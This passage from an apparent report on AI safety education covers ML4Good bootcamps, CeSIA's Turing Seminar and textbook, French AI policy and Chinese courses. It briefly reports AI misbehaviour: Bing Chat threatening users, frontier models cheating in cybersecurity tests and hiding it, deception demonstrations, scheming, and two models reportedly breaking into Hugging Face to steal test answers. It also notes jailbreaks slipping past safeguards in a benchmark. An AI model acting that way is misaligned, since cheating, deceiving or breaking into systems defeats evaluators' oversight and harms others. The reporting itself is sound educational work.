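For the early camps, two teachers and 16 to 20 trainees stayed in a lodge in the French countryside. The trainees started with PyTorch, a free software library for building neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, the trainee writes a loop that runs the calculation on some examples, measures the error in the answers, works out how a small change in each parameter would affect that error, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce it. The computer repeats these steps thousands of times.

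The trainees eventually wrote a transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT, from scratch. Its central operation is attention, which controls how much each earlier word affects the network's representation of the current one. In an invented example, the network processes "it" in "the phone broke when it fell" and gives "phone" a weight of 0.8 and "broke" a weight of 0.2. If it represents those two words by the numbers 10 and 5, the new number for "it" is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9, which comes mostly from "phone". A real transformer does this for every word, in many layers, with long lists of numbers instead of single ones. Training sets the parameters that produce the weights.

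The exercise is useful in a course on AI risk because trainees who type every line of the program can see that none contains a goal or a rule about honesty. They can also see that the finished model's behaviour depends on parameters the training loop adjusted, without having to take a lecturer's word for it. The camp then introduced reinforcement learning and the basics of interpretability. In reinforcement learning, a reward like the telephone company's point for each closed complaint becomes a line of code.

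In the evenings the teachers summarised the AGISF curriculum, discussed AI safety papers and hosted talks by machine-learning researchers. Participants therefore heard the main arguments in a few days instead of a couple of months, but mostly in summary and at the end of a long day. Near the end of the camp they spent more time reading and worked on their own small projects.

The proportions have since changed. *Experience report ML4Good AI safety bootcamp*, by a participant in the British camp of March 2024, describes a typical day with only an hour and a half of coding. The day began with a lecture on a topic such as transformers, followed by the coding and a workshop on a subject such as forecasting. After lunch, small groups spent four and a half hours on a project such as a literature review, then presented it between dinner and nine o'clock. The programme now also included governance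 and career planning.

In Singapore the main text was the *AI Safety Atlas*, a textbook from the French centre CeSIA, and participants had to read the first three chapters before they arrived. They had about ten hours for a final project. Many used it to arrange how they would hold each other to their plans after the camp, while the participant who wrote the Singapore account studied the inner workings of models that process speech. Participants also discussed their career plans in pairs and got comments from the instructors. The bootcamps share a core curriculum that the organisers keep revising, with less programming and more planning than in 2022.

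The British and Singaporean accounts suggest that Dana and colleagues were right about what a short camp can do. The participant in Britain was near the end of a two-year AI programme and had already read BlueDot's courses, so much of the technical material was familiar. The camp mostly changed this person's view of governance, which had seemed closed to someone with a technical background. The participant in Singapore had been unsure whether to go into AI safety, and left believing that useful work didn't require an advanced degree. The welcoming group contributed a lot to this, and an unwelcoming one would probably have put the participant off.

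Both writers learned that they could contribute, which is different from learning how to do research. They were also satisfied with the experience, and participants who were bored or unconvinced would have had less reason to write about it. The main complaint in the British account is that the days were too long and the later sessions were often less productive.

### From a French project to an international organisation

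EffiSciences first recruited in French. Its undated announcement, *ML for Good*, invites people who want to make AI beneficial for humanity to a large rented house with 20 others who share their interests. By 2023 Dana and colleagues had concluded that camps in English, open to candidates from other countries, were worth holding, and the quality of the applicants impressed them. The first two camps therefore probably served mostly French speakers.

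The camp spread partly through its graduates. A group in Lausanne grew out of the first French camp and held a Swiss one in February 2023, with help from EffiSciences, which was also helping organisers in Germany. EffiSciences offered new organisers teachers, a programme, exercise notebooks and advice on logistics. A local group had to find participants and a house, but could avoid spending months writing a technical course.

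Recruitment within Europe soon became international. *Apply to the ML4Good in June!* (2024), a notice from the Polytechnic University of Valencia, invited applications from students in France, Italy, Spain, Poland and Sweden. *ML4Good Germany Camp 2024* describes a camp in a huge, remote house with 25 participants from mostly European countries, five teaching assistants, three organisers and a cook. CeSIA's *AI Safety Courses* lists later camps in Latin America, Asia and Canada, and one that received funding from Erasmus+, the European Union's programme for education and exchanges. Most of ML4Good's other disclosed funding comes from Open Philanthropy.

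Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good* (2025) records a grant of £114,504, or about $140,000, in January 2025, after earlier support in May 2024. The June 2025 grant was almost seven times as large. By then ML4Good had become a separate organisation with a board. In an interview with Gaspar, Carolina Oliveira, who worked for ML4Good at the time, said it had just become a full-time operation when she joined. Before that, organisers had run it one camp at a time. It had two full-time staff, hired its teachers and assistants as contractors, and was running 12 camps that year.

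Oliveira put the average cost of a camp at €30,000, or €1,500 for each of 20 participants. The cheapest had cost €22,000, and one with 26 participants about €40,000. Pay for teachers, assistants and a cook was the largest expense, followed by the venue, which cost far more in Britain than in Brazil or Colombia. She thought the camps had probably been more expensive when organisers arranged each one separately. The French figures are evidence against this, since 18 people at €900 each comes to only €16,200. But that total may leave out much unpaid work, because EffiSciences had about 20 volunteers as well as four employees.

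ML4Good also began to teach people who do not program. Its first governance camp, held from 17 to 27 July 2025 for applicants based in Europe, required no technical knowledge. ML4Good said participants would compare governance frameworks, analyse policies, practise public speaking, and plan and criticise projects. While her colleagues were still writing the curriculum, Oliveira said about 40% of it came from the technical course. The new material included the history of the EU's AI Act and workshops on talking to lawmakers and the public.

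ML4Good scheduled six camps for spring 2026 and announced four more for the autumn (ML4Good, 2026). Each lasts eight days, has about 20 places and is in English.

| Season | Technical track | Governance and strategy track |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | Western Europe, Central Europe, South Africa, Canada | Europe, South Africa |
| Autumn 2026 | Britain, France | France, twice |

The last French camp is due to start on 19 October. ML4Good expected to add a date in East Asia but does not seem to have confirmed one. In the autumn, EA's *Opportunities Board* listed only the English Midlands and a site near Lyon for the technical track. The 2025 Singapore camp is therefore the only Asian camp that clearly took place.

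A common curriculum suits the technical track better than the governance track, because transformers work the same way everywhere but laws differ. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not apply to a South African ministry in the way it applies to a French one. Local partners can help adapt the lessons, and *Spring '26 bootcamps*, an AI-generated listing for the EA site, says that ML4Good works with groups such as AI Safety South Africa. But the lessons will still be European if these partners only find participants and a venue.

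### What became of the first 36 participants

Dana and colleagues report that 36 people attended the first two French camps and that 16 of them, or 44%, were later "highly involved" in the field. Two hackathons that EffiSciences ran in the same period attracted about 150 students, of whom three became highly involved. The camps' rate is far higher, but the two groups of students were different to begin with. Someone who spends ten days studying AI safety in the countryside probably already cares about it more than a hackathon attendee, who may only be curious.

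"Highly involved" is also a broad category. Across all of EffiSciences' activities, it covered people who were convinced of the problem and were doing something about it. That included internships and policy work, but also studying, writing blog posts or helping to teach a course, so someone who only read about the subject a few hours a week could arguably qualify.

To allow for such differences, Dana and colleagues estimated a "counterfactual full-time equivalent". A full-time equivalent is the amount of work that one full-time person does, so two people working half-time count as one. "Counterfactual" means that the organisers count only work that would not have happened without them. They do not publish a formula, but the definition implies something like this:

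C = (a₁ − b₁) + (a₂ − b₂) + … + (aₙ − bₙ)

Here a is the share of a full working week that a participant will spend on AI safety in the coming months, and b is the share they would have spent without the camp. Three invented participants illustrate the calculation. Ana now works on AI safety full-time but had an even chance of doing so anyway, so she adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Bruno had never heard of the subject and now spends two days a week on it, which adds 0.4. Chloé works on it full-time but had accepted the job before the camp, so she adds nothing. All three are highly involved, but together they add only 0.9 of a full-time person.

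Dana and colleagues estimate that the two French camps produced 7.4 additional full-time people, or 3.7 per camp. That is about 0.2 for each of the 36 participants, or 0.46 for each of the 16 if they accounted for the whole effect. At €900 per participant, the two camps cost about €32,400, or roughly €4,400 per additional full-time person. That would be a remarkably low cost if those people went on to do useful research for years.

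The weak part of the calculation is b. Organisers can ask graduates how they spend their time, but nobody can observe what they would have done without the camps. Suppose the 16 together did the work of ten full-time people. An estimate of 7.4 would then mean that 2.6 of the ten would have been working on AI safety anyway. If the true number was six, the camps added four people, and the cost of each rises to €8,100. The published results don't show which number is closer to the truth, and the people who made the estimate had run the camps and were raising money at the time.

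The total for all EffiSciences' activities, 43 people and 23 full-time equivalents, also includes the AI safety unit's own founders and volunteers. Organisers can reasonably count their own careers as a result of founding an organisation, but someone deciding whether to pay for another camp needs to know about the participants.

Even the 2023 figure for the camps is not evidence about teaching in English, because it comes from the two French camps held before ML4Good began recruiting internationally. The camps could be just as effective in English, or more so if wider recruitment attracts better applicants.

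No later evaluation of ML4Good with a comparison group appears to be public. Participants agree to fill in surveys after the camp, so the organisation should have more information than it has released. In its announcements, the organisation mentions graduates at the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), the European Commission, CeSIA, the Future of Life Institute and MATS, a research training programme, but gives no numbers. Twelve camps of 20 people would produce 240 graduates in a year, and a list like this could reflect anything from a handful of successes to more than a hundred.

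ML4Good is not unusual in this. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), an audit of 17 other programmes by an evaluation specialist, found that none had published results for a comparison group. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. The audit quotes Jamie Bernardi, formerly of BlueDot, who wrote in 2024 that people take a course because the topic already interests them, so organisers can never know which of the participants' later steps the course caused. This applies even more to ML4Good now than in 2022, because it looks for applicants who have already taken a first step into the field, such as a BlueDot course, and Oliveira said that interviewers care most about motivation and future plans. Such applicants are the most likely to enter the field even without a camp.

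A fairer comparison would use the applicants who narrowly missed a place. Oliveira said that a camp typically gets 130 to 150 applications, interviews about 40 people and accepts 20. If the interviewers ranked those 40, those ranked 11 to 20 would probably be much like those ranked 21 to 30, except that the first group went to a camp. The audit suggests checking whether each person works full-time on AI safety 18 months later, which is often possible from public profiles. Organisers would need the applicants' consent or another lawful basis for using their data, but they would not have to turn away anyone they wanted to admit.

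Suppose, as a made-up example, that 30% of the narrow admits and 20% of the near misses were working in the field by then. The camp would have added ten people for every 100 it taught, or two for a camp of 20, at about €15,000 per added person. Twelve camps would give only 120 people in each group, so the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points, and the true effect could be anywhere from nothing to 21 points. Two years of camps would narrow the range to between 2 and 18 points. ML4Good repeats a similar camp so often that it is one of the few programmes that could collect enough cases fairly quickly on its own.

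Such a study would show whether camps change careers, but not whether they add anyone to the field. If a graduate gets a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have taken, the graduate benefits but the field gets no more work done. The audit cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026 alone. If so, one more beginner applying for junior research posts may add much less to the field than one did in 2022. ML4Good has sensibly recruited more people with work experience, whom Oliveira considered easier to place.

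### An international minority, and where it goes next

Critics can accept that the camps work and still object to whom they serve. Teaching in English selects for students who already read foreign papers and have friends abroad, and who may have been planning to leave. An intensive camp then introduces them to employers in London, Brussels and Berkeley. On this view, a camp in São Paulo or Cape Town mainly helps foreign organisations recruit, and the host country gains little.

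The criticism is right about selection. Besides knowing the language, a participant needs 10 to 20 hours to prepare, more than a week away from work or study, and usually the money for travel. Oliveira herself said that ML4Good found it hard to reach people outside its existing circle and had not worked out what to say to them. Its notices are in English and appear on EA websites, so the people who see them tend to know the subject already. Still, the cohorts were not uniform, and the British one included both people who had never heard of EA or the alignment problem and people who worked full-time in EA organisations.

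The evidence that graduates leave their home countries is weaker. ML4Good's list of employers includes two natural choices for a French graduate, CeSIA and the European Commission, but no equivalent for a Colombian or Indonesian one. Dana and colleagues found that many top students in France wanted internships at home but could not find any in AI safety. Jakarta probably has even fewer openings than Paris did. A graduate who emigrates for lack of local openings would have done so even if the course had been taught in Indonesian.

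ML4Good does try to build groups that last. In its 2026 application form, it tells people to choose a camp in their own part of the world, to reduce travel and create regional communities. Lausanne is the clearest success, since people from one camp formed a group that held the next. Participants in Brazil also formed local groups after a camp there. ML4Good could test the objection more directly by publishing where its graduates lived when they applied and where they live two years later.

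Some programmes avoid the problem by not requiring travel. One is TARA, a part-time technical course that teaches the curriculum of ARENA, a more technical programme from which ML4Good has also borrowed. *Yanni Kyriacos's quick takes* describes 14 weeks of Saturday sessions in Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane, Manila, Tokyo and Singapore, for people who cannot relocate or interrupt their careers. The first round of 2026 had accepted about 75 people. Participants see the same group in the same city every week, which the failed French study groups lacked.

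A reading group in Hong Kong asks for even less commitment. Members read one text in advance, discuss it for two hours in the evening and then go for drinks, and newcomers can come for the drinks alone. The first text was *Machines of Loving Grace*, an English essay by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. The group also advertises in English, but members may well discuss the texts in another language, since many people in Hong Kong move between Cantonese, Mandarin and English. The evenings are open to people who would never apply for a residential camp, though they don't teach technical skills such as building a transformer.

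None of these formats creates a job for the people who finish them. In 2023, Dana and colleagues described the existing routes into research as clogged. They planned to offer internships at EffiSciences, looked into opening a research laboratory at a leading university in Paris, and wanted French public institutions to create research posts in AI safety.

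## Courses built inside French institutions

### The case for building at home

Bootcamp graduates in France needed a next step, and many French research careers run through universities and public laboratories. The people who started the camps therefore also tried to make AI risk an ordinary academic subject, with credits, exams and eventually research posts. On this view, a foreign reading list's lack of academic standing is as much a problem as its language. A student in Paris earned no credits for taking AGISF, and the student's professors had little reason to have heard of it.

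Dana and colleagues took AI ethics as their model. French universities already accept that subject, so professors can easily teach it and find support for their research. Dana and colleagues believed that the most scientifically grounded parts of AI safety could win the same acceptance, and that students would then no longer have to choose between AI safety and an academic career.

The same reasoning applies outside universities. A ministry can ask a Paris centre whose staff know French and European law to comment on a draft, and viewers may listen to a presenter they have followed for years. CeSIA also argues that policymakers pick up concerns from their families, colleagues and communities, so public understanding eventually affects policy.

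In return, the organisers have to win other people's approval. A university may welcome the parts of the subject that look most like existing science and leave out the parts that worry the organisers most. Setting an exam on interpretability is much easier than setting one on whether people could lose control of a future AI system.

### The Turing Seminar

The Turing Seminar was the first test of this plan. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who co-wrote EffiSciences' 2023 report, has taught it since 2022 at the École normale supérieure in Paris (ENS Ulm) and in the MVA (mathematics, vision and learning) master's at ENS Paris-Saclay. Dana and colleagues call the MVA the most prestigious AI programme in France. Segerie took the degree in 2020–21 (Segerie, 2026), which probably made it easier to propose a course there.

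The original course had ten two-hour sessions and about 1,000 slides. Segerie began with what the best AI systems could do, then presented a threat model, an account of how such systems could cause serious harm. The last sessions covered interpretability, first in networks that process images and then in transformers. The organisers also worked with other researchers on a final exam about AI safety for those researchers' own courses.

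Manifund's *AI Safety Textbook*, a funding appeal for the book that grew out of the seminar, describes the syllabus as "loosely inspired" by AGISF. The seminar kept AGISF's general order, from capabilities to risks to technical remedies, and added a good deal of interpretability. The teaching method changed more, from AGISF's group discussions to lectures with exercises after each part and ten-minute discussions in some sessions.

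EffiSciences also condensed the seminar into a single training day with less technical detail. It held three of these days for a total of 45 students. Each day cost about €100 for food, or less than €7 per student if the teachers' time is counted as free. The slides and recordings are in French, and CeSIA has also put the full course on YouTube in French. A French student who reads little English can now follow a whole course on AI risk, which nobody had managed to offer by translating AGISF.

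The seminar did badly at recruiting people. Of its first 40 students, five were looking for further training and two were going to teach the course the following year. That is at most seven people, or 17.5% of the class, while Dana and colleagues counted 44% of the first French bootcamp participants as highly involved. As with the hackathons, part of the gap comes from who signed up, since some master's students may just have needed a course that fitted their timetable.

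Dana and colleagues admit that the seminar "hasn't been a very efficient way of engaging people", which they attribute partly to the shortage of AI safety internships in France. They still consider it worthwhile because it improved their credibility and their relationship with the universities, and because it proved that interpretability was mature enough to teach.

Later events give this some support. CeSIA's list of courses includes a later version with seven two-hour sessions and a project, and Segerie was still teaching the seminar in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Atlas*, a second appeal for the textbook, puts attendance at the two schools at about 100 students a year. The universities have kept the course for four years, but nobody seems to have measured whether it makes students or professors take loss of control more seriously.

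### Demonstrations before theory

Segerie co-founded CeSIA in March 2024, after heading EffiSciences' AI safety unit for two years. Within its first year, CeSIA had eight employees and three freelancers, and it was advising the French government as well as teaching. Its funders included foreign organizations such as Longview Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a Swedish foundation.

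When CeSIA presents AI risk, it generally tries to show failures that researchers have already demonstrated and to avoid "theoretical stuff like the orthogonality thesis". That thesis, which Nick Bostrom named, holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system would not have to be wise or kind. It does not imply that a dangerous goal is likely.

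The abstract of Segerie's talk *An introduction to AI Safety*, listed by the engineering school Télécom Paris, gives the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened users although its developers had trained it to help them. He presents this as a failure of generalisation, in which a system trained on one set of data behaves badly in situations the data did not cover.

CeSIA also produces its own demonstrations. Its BELLS benchmark tests safeguards, which are separate programs that monitor a language model's inputs and outputs. One test uses jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions. Every safeguard detected less than 34.2% of the jailbreaks in at least one set. An engineering student can rerun a test like this, and a sceptical official can look at the results without first accepting any view about AGI.

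However, showing how current systems fail does not explain why future ones would be dangerous. In the invented telephone company, the chatbot closed complaints without solving them. A student may object that a cleverer chatbot would have understood what the company wanted. The teacher has to answer that the chatbot might understand and still close the complaints, because training rewarded closing them. This is the orthogonality thesis, even if the teacher doesn't use the term. Without this explanation, the student can reasonably conclude that a better chatbot would solve the problem.

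CeSIA's July 2026 newsletter, *Attachez vos ceintures* ("Fasten your seatbelts"), reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found that every frontier model it tested had tried to cheat in cybersecurity exercises. Some did not admit it when asked. Systems that capable could presumably tell that the examiners did not want them to cheat. This shows that a competent system can still behave badly, though not that a much more capable one would try to take power.

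Teachers can also combine the two approaches. *Introduction to AI safety* (2024) outlines a 50-minute talk at Lycée Thiers for students in *classes préparatoires*, intensive courses for the entrance exams of schools such as ENS. The speaker explained how training could lead to reward hacking and instrumental convergence, then presented early signs of these problems in chatbots, including Apollo Research's demonstration of deception. The talk also gave an overview of current research. For students who do a lot of mathematics, theory followed by evidence seems at least as good as evidence alone.

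CeSIA's textbook, *AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024), goes well beyond demonstrated failures. It includes chapters on why it is hard to specify what people want and why a system might learn unintended goals. It also discusses scheming, in which a system pretends to share its developers' goals. CeSIA's choice therefore mostly affects what newcomers hear first. That is easier to defend than leaving the theory out, since someone who has seen a model deceive its testers has a reason to ask why.

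Demonstrations also have to be accurate, and dramatic examples are easy to oversell. On Manifund, a bootcamp teacher praised a talk based on the Atlas's risk chapter but complained about its treatment of two studies of biological misuse. He said it left out serious errors in the plans that models produced in one study, and the expert help behind the result of the other, though he would still rather have the talk at a bootcamp than not. A student who later discovers such an omission may start to doubt the sound examples too.

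### YouTube and red lines

CeSIA has reached its largest audiences through YouTubers and broadcasters. It advised, gave interviews to or otherwise helped nine French YouTubers, and Segerie now puts the most successful video at four million views. He has also appeared on TF1, the main French television channel, and on the public radio station France Inter.

When the video had three million views, CeSIA estimated that it had reached almost 10% of French YouTube users. This assumed that half the population, about 34 million people, uses the site, which gives a share of about 9%. The true share was probably lower, because some people watch a video twice and French speakers also live in Belgium, Canada and much of Africa, but it was still very large for this subject. Nobody seems to have published what viewers remembered or did afterwards.

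CeSIA published a newspaper op-ed with Yoshua Bengio, a Paris-born Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI. Its title translates as "It is urgent to define red lines that must not be crossed". Red lines are flat prohibitions, and CeSIA's later examples include autonomous cyberweapons, help with developing weapons of mass destruction, and AI systems that evade human control.

This framing suits a general audience because people can agree to forbid something without agreeing on how likely it is. A minister who puts the chance of loss of control at one in a thousand and a researcher who puts it at one in three can sign the same text. They may later disagree about which experiments come too close to what it forbids, or how to check what a company is doing in its own data centres.

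CeSIA, The Future Society and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI took the op-ed's idea further by organising an international appeal, launched during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA* is the French version of this appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which now has more than 300 prominent supporters. In this case, a French centre helped write the message that other countries received. CeSIA concedes that prohibitions are not enough without enforcement, and in 2026 it contributed to a model treaty intended to provide it.

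### A French textbook in English

The *AI Safety Atlas* began as a textbook version of the Turing Seminar. It was written to replace what Manifund calls a "patchwork" of links to blog posts and papers, such as AGISF, whose readings vary in style and difficulty. The nine chapters cover capabilities, risks, strategies, governance, evaluations, specification, generalisation, scalable oversight (supervising systems on tasks that people cannot easily check) and interpretability. A textbook is also easier to translate, because CeSIA can give permission for the whole text at once.

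The French centre wrote its textbook in English. The 2025 funding appeal included plans for professional translations, with Mandarin as the first priority, while French, German and Portuguese had only volunteers. The Mandarin version depended on raising €134,000, the third of four funding levels. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Atlas* (2025), a directory entry last modified in July 2026, lists English as the only language. No finished translation seems to have appeared, so students in Paris can hear the lectures in French but have to read the book in English.

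The choice of English makes more sense given who uses the course. AI Safety Atlas' *Impact* counts about 100 students a year at the two ENS schools, 250 at ML4Good bootcamps and more than 300 in a single quarter of 2025 through AI Safety Collab, a network of local courses. CeSIA also lists users in Hungary, Norway, India, Vancouver and Latin America, as well as a Russian-speaking group called Paperclip Minimizers. A French text would have been no use to most of them. CeSIA set out to give France its own course, but it now also supplies English-language courses to other countries.

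The totals are less certain than the list of places. In early 2025 the Atlas claimed more than 400 students in six months, and by 2026 Segerie gave a total of more than 1,000. The figure of 7,300 independent readers a year is a projection from website traffic. CeSIA's list of courses puts AI Safety Collab's largest cohort at 236 people, which is hard to reconcile with 300 students in a quarter unless the larger number includes several cohorts or partner courses.

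Students rated the newer chapters 4.2 out of 5 on average and the older ones 3.7. Such ratings help the writers decide what to revise, but they don't measure how much students learned. A former co-leader of the Turing Seminar gives a more specific reason to use the book, saying that its discussion guide covered most of the preparation for a class. The book has no fixed edition. It is dated 2024 in the suggested citation and 2025 in Segerie's CV, and the online text keeps changing, so two classes a year apart may have read noticeably different versions.

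### The French setting

CeSIA had to present all this in a country that wants to be a leading producer of AI. France is home to Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of language models, and to offices of Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It also strongly favors open models, which anyone can download and run. Supporters see them as a way to depend less on American companies. CeSIA worries that open models make misuse harder to contain, because a developer cannot withdraw a model once thousands of people have copies. It also worries that a future model might spread by itself.

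CeSIA has avoided a blunt attack on open models, which would have made it an opponent of French industrial policy. It invited Mistral to its round tables, together with the data-protection authority, the national cybersecurity agency and the OECD. Its July 2026 newsletter makes the point about open models with a Chinese example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models and was released without any published safety evaluation. This avoids asking French readers to choose between safety and Mistral, although the same argument would apply to an equally powerful French model.

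The European Union's AI Act gave CeSIA a second opportunity. France had expressed serious reservations during the negotiations. In a November 2023 *Le Monde* op-ed, *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l’intelligence artificielle affaiblirait la position*, Bengio, Chatila, Miailhe and 11 other specialists argued that giving up on ambitious rules would weaken Europe's historic position. CeSIA later contributed to the code of practice that explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the Act. In its 2026 newsletter, CeSIA presents enforcement as a question of sovereignty, arguing that a Europe that cannot apply its own laws is not fully in charge of itself. French politicians who want European AI companies often appeal to sovereignty too.

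The Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025 brought CeSIA closer to the government. CeSIA helped organise a symposium with Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the final report of the expert consultation cited it 11 times. Just before the summit, France created INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI whose name, like CeSIA's, uses *sécurité* for safety. According to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025), INESIA brings together existing bodies, including the cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria, without creating a new legal structure. CeSIA had advised the government on such a body, but many others wanted one too, so it is hard to say how much difference CeSIA made.

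But the government's main message, as President Emmanuel Macron told the summit, was that "France will accelerate". France later supported the Digital Omnibus, a law that postpones the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by more than a year. It took effect in July 2026, according to The National Law Review. Access to officials is valuable, but it has not visibly changed that policy.

In universities, AI ethics was the field closest to CeSIA's work and a possible competitor. One established course, École polytechnique's *Seminar on Ethical Issues and Novel Applications of AI*, covers ethical questions for engineers, changes in the law, and new products and business models. Dana and colleagues didn't want to displace such courses. They described AI ethics and AI safety as overlapping and complementary, and hoped to interest ethics researchers in safety questions. This approach is sensible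 for a newcomer with a few volunteers, but it depends on professors agreeing to teach loss of control alongside subjects they already find urgent.

CeSIA has since moved towards policy. Its earlier newsletter *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?* listed training first in its description of the organisation. By February 2026, *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* described CeSIA as a centre of expertise and an independent think tank. Segerie now describes a team of seven with three strategic tracks, for France, Europe and international agreements. The seminar continues, but none of the tracks is devoted to education.

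### Critics, and the incidents of 2026

The most powerful French critics think safety rules will leave Europe behind. CeSIA responds to three versions of this complaint in *Attachez vos ceintures*. Some critics say Europe is adopting AI too slowly, and CeSIA replies that the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to a handful of leading developers and impose nothing on users. Others blame the Act for Europe's lag, but CeSIA points out that the law did not exist when ChatGPT appeared and applies to foreign companies too. Others fear for innovation, and CeSIA answers that aviation flourished because of safety standards.

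The first reply is the strongest. The second is weaker than it looks, because the Commission proposed the Act in 2021 and investors can react to a law before it applies. The comparison with aviation suits a country that builds Airbus airliners, but it only partly fits AI. European rules require any single failure that could destroy a large aircraft to have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour, and the regulator's own pilots take part in test flights. AI developers largely assess themselves, against thresholds they set. But aircraft engineers can estimate failure rates from tested parts, and nobody knows how to do that for a neural network. The analogy is a good argument for outside inspectors, but they would still need something reliable to measure.

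CeSIA also appeals to public opinion. Its *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA* reports a poll that it commissioned from OpinionWay and published in May 2026. Only 8% of respondents wanted to speed up AI development in France and Europe, while 42% wanted to slow it sharply or pause it. Three-quarters feared losing control of some AI systems. The headline is fair, but if the answers were exclusive, half the respondents chose neither of these options. People who tell a pollster they are worried may also still rank AI well below housing or wages.

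Others object to the tone. *IA et cybersécurité* (2026), a note from the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, a French advisory council, responded to Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The council described reactions as ranging from panic to denial, and began its analysis by noting that cybersecurity has always involved a balance between attack and defence. CeSIA's *Téléphone rouge* instead stresses that the newest models had pulled ahead of an already exponential trend and could finish projects that take an experienced expert several hours. But CeSIA's May newsletter also contains evidence for the council's view, reporting that Mythos helped Mozilla find 271 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Defenders may eventually benefit, but they need time to install the fixes.

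A broader criticism, familiar in France as elsewhere, is that people who warn about machines taking control treat software as if it had a human kind of intelligence and draw attention away from the companies that sell it. CeSIA has no single reply to this, but its newsletters cover present harms as well as loss of control. The May issue lists a lawsuit against OpenAI over a mass shooting and discusses deepfakes, scams and damage to children's mental health. This gives readers who care mainly about present harms a reason to keep reading, though some may conclude that loss of control is just one more harm among many.

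CeSIA also uses the incidents of 2026 most clearly in its newsletters. The July issue leads with the Hugging Face attack, which happened that month. The textbook takes longer to update. Its writers estimated that upgrading one section takes at least 20 hours, and each chapter has three to five sections. Revising all nine chapters would take 540 to 900 hours, or roughly four to six months for one person working a 35-hour week. The Atlas's chapter outline mentions no incident from 2026, so a teacher who wants current examples will probably have to add them.

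Courses that cover recent incidents quickly may have to revisit them as new findings appear. In July, CeSIA wrote that two OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. METR, which investigated the attack independently, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the scoring worked. Either version illustrates reward misspecification, but the two suggest different motives, so a class that discussed the incident in July would need to return to it in September.

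## Chinese reading groups and the case for separating AI risk from effective altruism

### What a Chinese speaker can join

A student in Paris can take the Turing Seminar for credit or watch it at home in French, but an equivalent in Mandarin is harder to find. China has many AI safety researchers, and its officials often talk about the subject, but there is little public record of courses for beginners.

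Concordia AI's Chinese name, 安远AI, joins the characters for "safe" and "far". According to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a profile of its founder for a Singapore conference, it is a social enterprise in Beijing that focuses on AI safety and governance, and Tse was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he changed fields. The profile does not mention effective altruism.

Most of Concordia AI's events are for people who already work on AI or policy. In December 2023, it chaired a session on the safety of the most capable AI systems at a forum organised by Tsinghua University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The guests included Zhang Bo, a veteran Chinese AI scientist. In July 2026, it held a forum in Shanghai with Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese researchers Zhou Bowen and Xue Lan. The invitation to a smaller seminar in Singapore, Concordia AI's *Frontier AI Safety in 2026*,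 showed 17 people planning to attend. The translated lecture series described earlier was closer to a course, but no syllabus or attendance figures for a Concordia course seem to be public.

Swarma Club, a Chinese community for people interested in complex systems, reportedly ran a reading group on AI safety and alignment with Concordia. This may well be true, but no announcement, reading list or head count has turned up to confirm it. The club's site, 集智俱乐部, describes another group, "AI by Complexity", which more than 100 people had joined. On the opening evening, six speakers gave talks of 25 or 30 minutes each, on subjects such as the idea that intelligence is a form of compression, with 20 minutes left for discussion.

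AGISF gave about six people an hour and a half to argue with each other. Swarma's format needs no trained facilitators and reaches many more people, but someone who doubts that an AI system would seek power gets little chance to say so. The complexity group also had a different purpose, which was to understand AI models as complex systems and design better ones.

At least one university course has published dates. Tsinghua University's *Safety of Large Language Models* (2025) lists three morning classes a week from 16 to 25 April 2025, in person and on Zoom, for a total of five classes, or about 12 hours. The course is for graduate students and professionals who already know machine learning. The lecture list in *Safety of Large Language Models* from BIMSA, the Beijing mathematics institute that offered the course, begins with transformers and training, then covers false statements by models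 and deliberate attacks on them. The course also covers ways to align models with human intentions, but its description, which is in English, does not mention loss of control. Neither institution gives attendance figures.

Peking University has more original material. Yang Yaodong's team there published a long survey of alignment research in 2023. The university's *LLM Safety Alignment Center* lists the team's four principles, abbreviated RICE: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. A system should behave reliably in unusual conditions, people should be able to understand and direct it, and it should respect human values.

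The team also developed Safe RLHF, a version of training on human feedback. The ordinary method gives each answer a single score. Safe RLHF learns two scores from separate human judgements, a reward R for helpfulness and a cost C for harm. It then looks for the model with the highest average reward whose average cost stays below a limit, d. In practice, the training maximises

R − λ(C − d)

where λ is the weight on harm. The weight rises as long as the average cost is above the limit.

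In the invented telephone company, R could be the number of complaints the chatbot closes and C the number it closes without solving, with d set at zero. The honest chatbot closes and solves 60, so it scores 60 whatever λ is. The other closes 100 but leaves 90 of them unsolved. If λ is 0.2, it scores 100 − 18 = 82, which still beats the honest chatbot. But C is above d, so λ rises, and at 0.5 the score falls to 55, below the honest chatbot's. The method depends on somebody counting the unsolved complaints. If customers give up and stop calling, C stays low and the company has the same problem as before.

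A technically trained student could therefore learn a lot about alignment from Chinese researchers. The university does not seem to have published a syllabus or attendance figures for teaching based on this work in Chinese. A civil servant or a first-year student would need less technical material. In 2023, however, a Chinese writer argued that paying researchers would build the field better than recruiting beginners.

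### Lao Mein's argument

Lao Mein is the pseudonym of a writer in China who had worked at small companies. He made his case in posts on LessWrong, ending with a numbered summary in *AI Safety in China: Part 2*.

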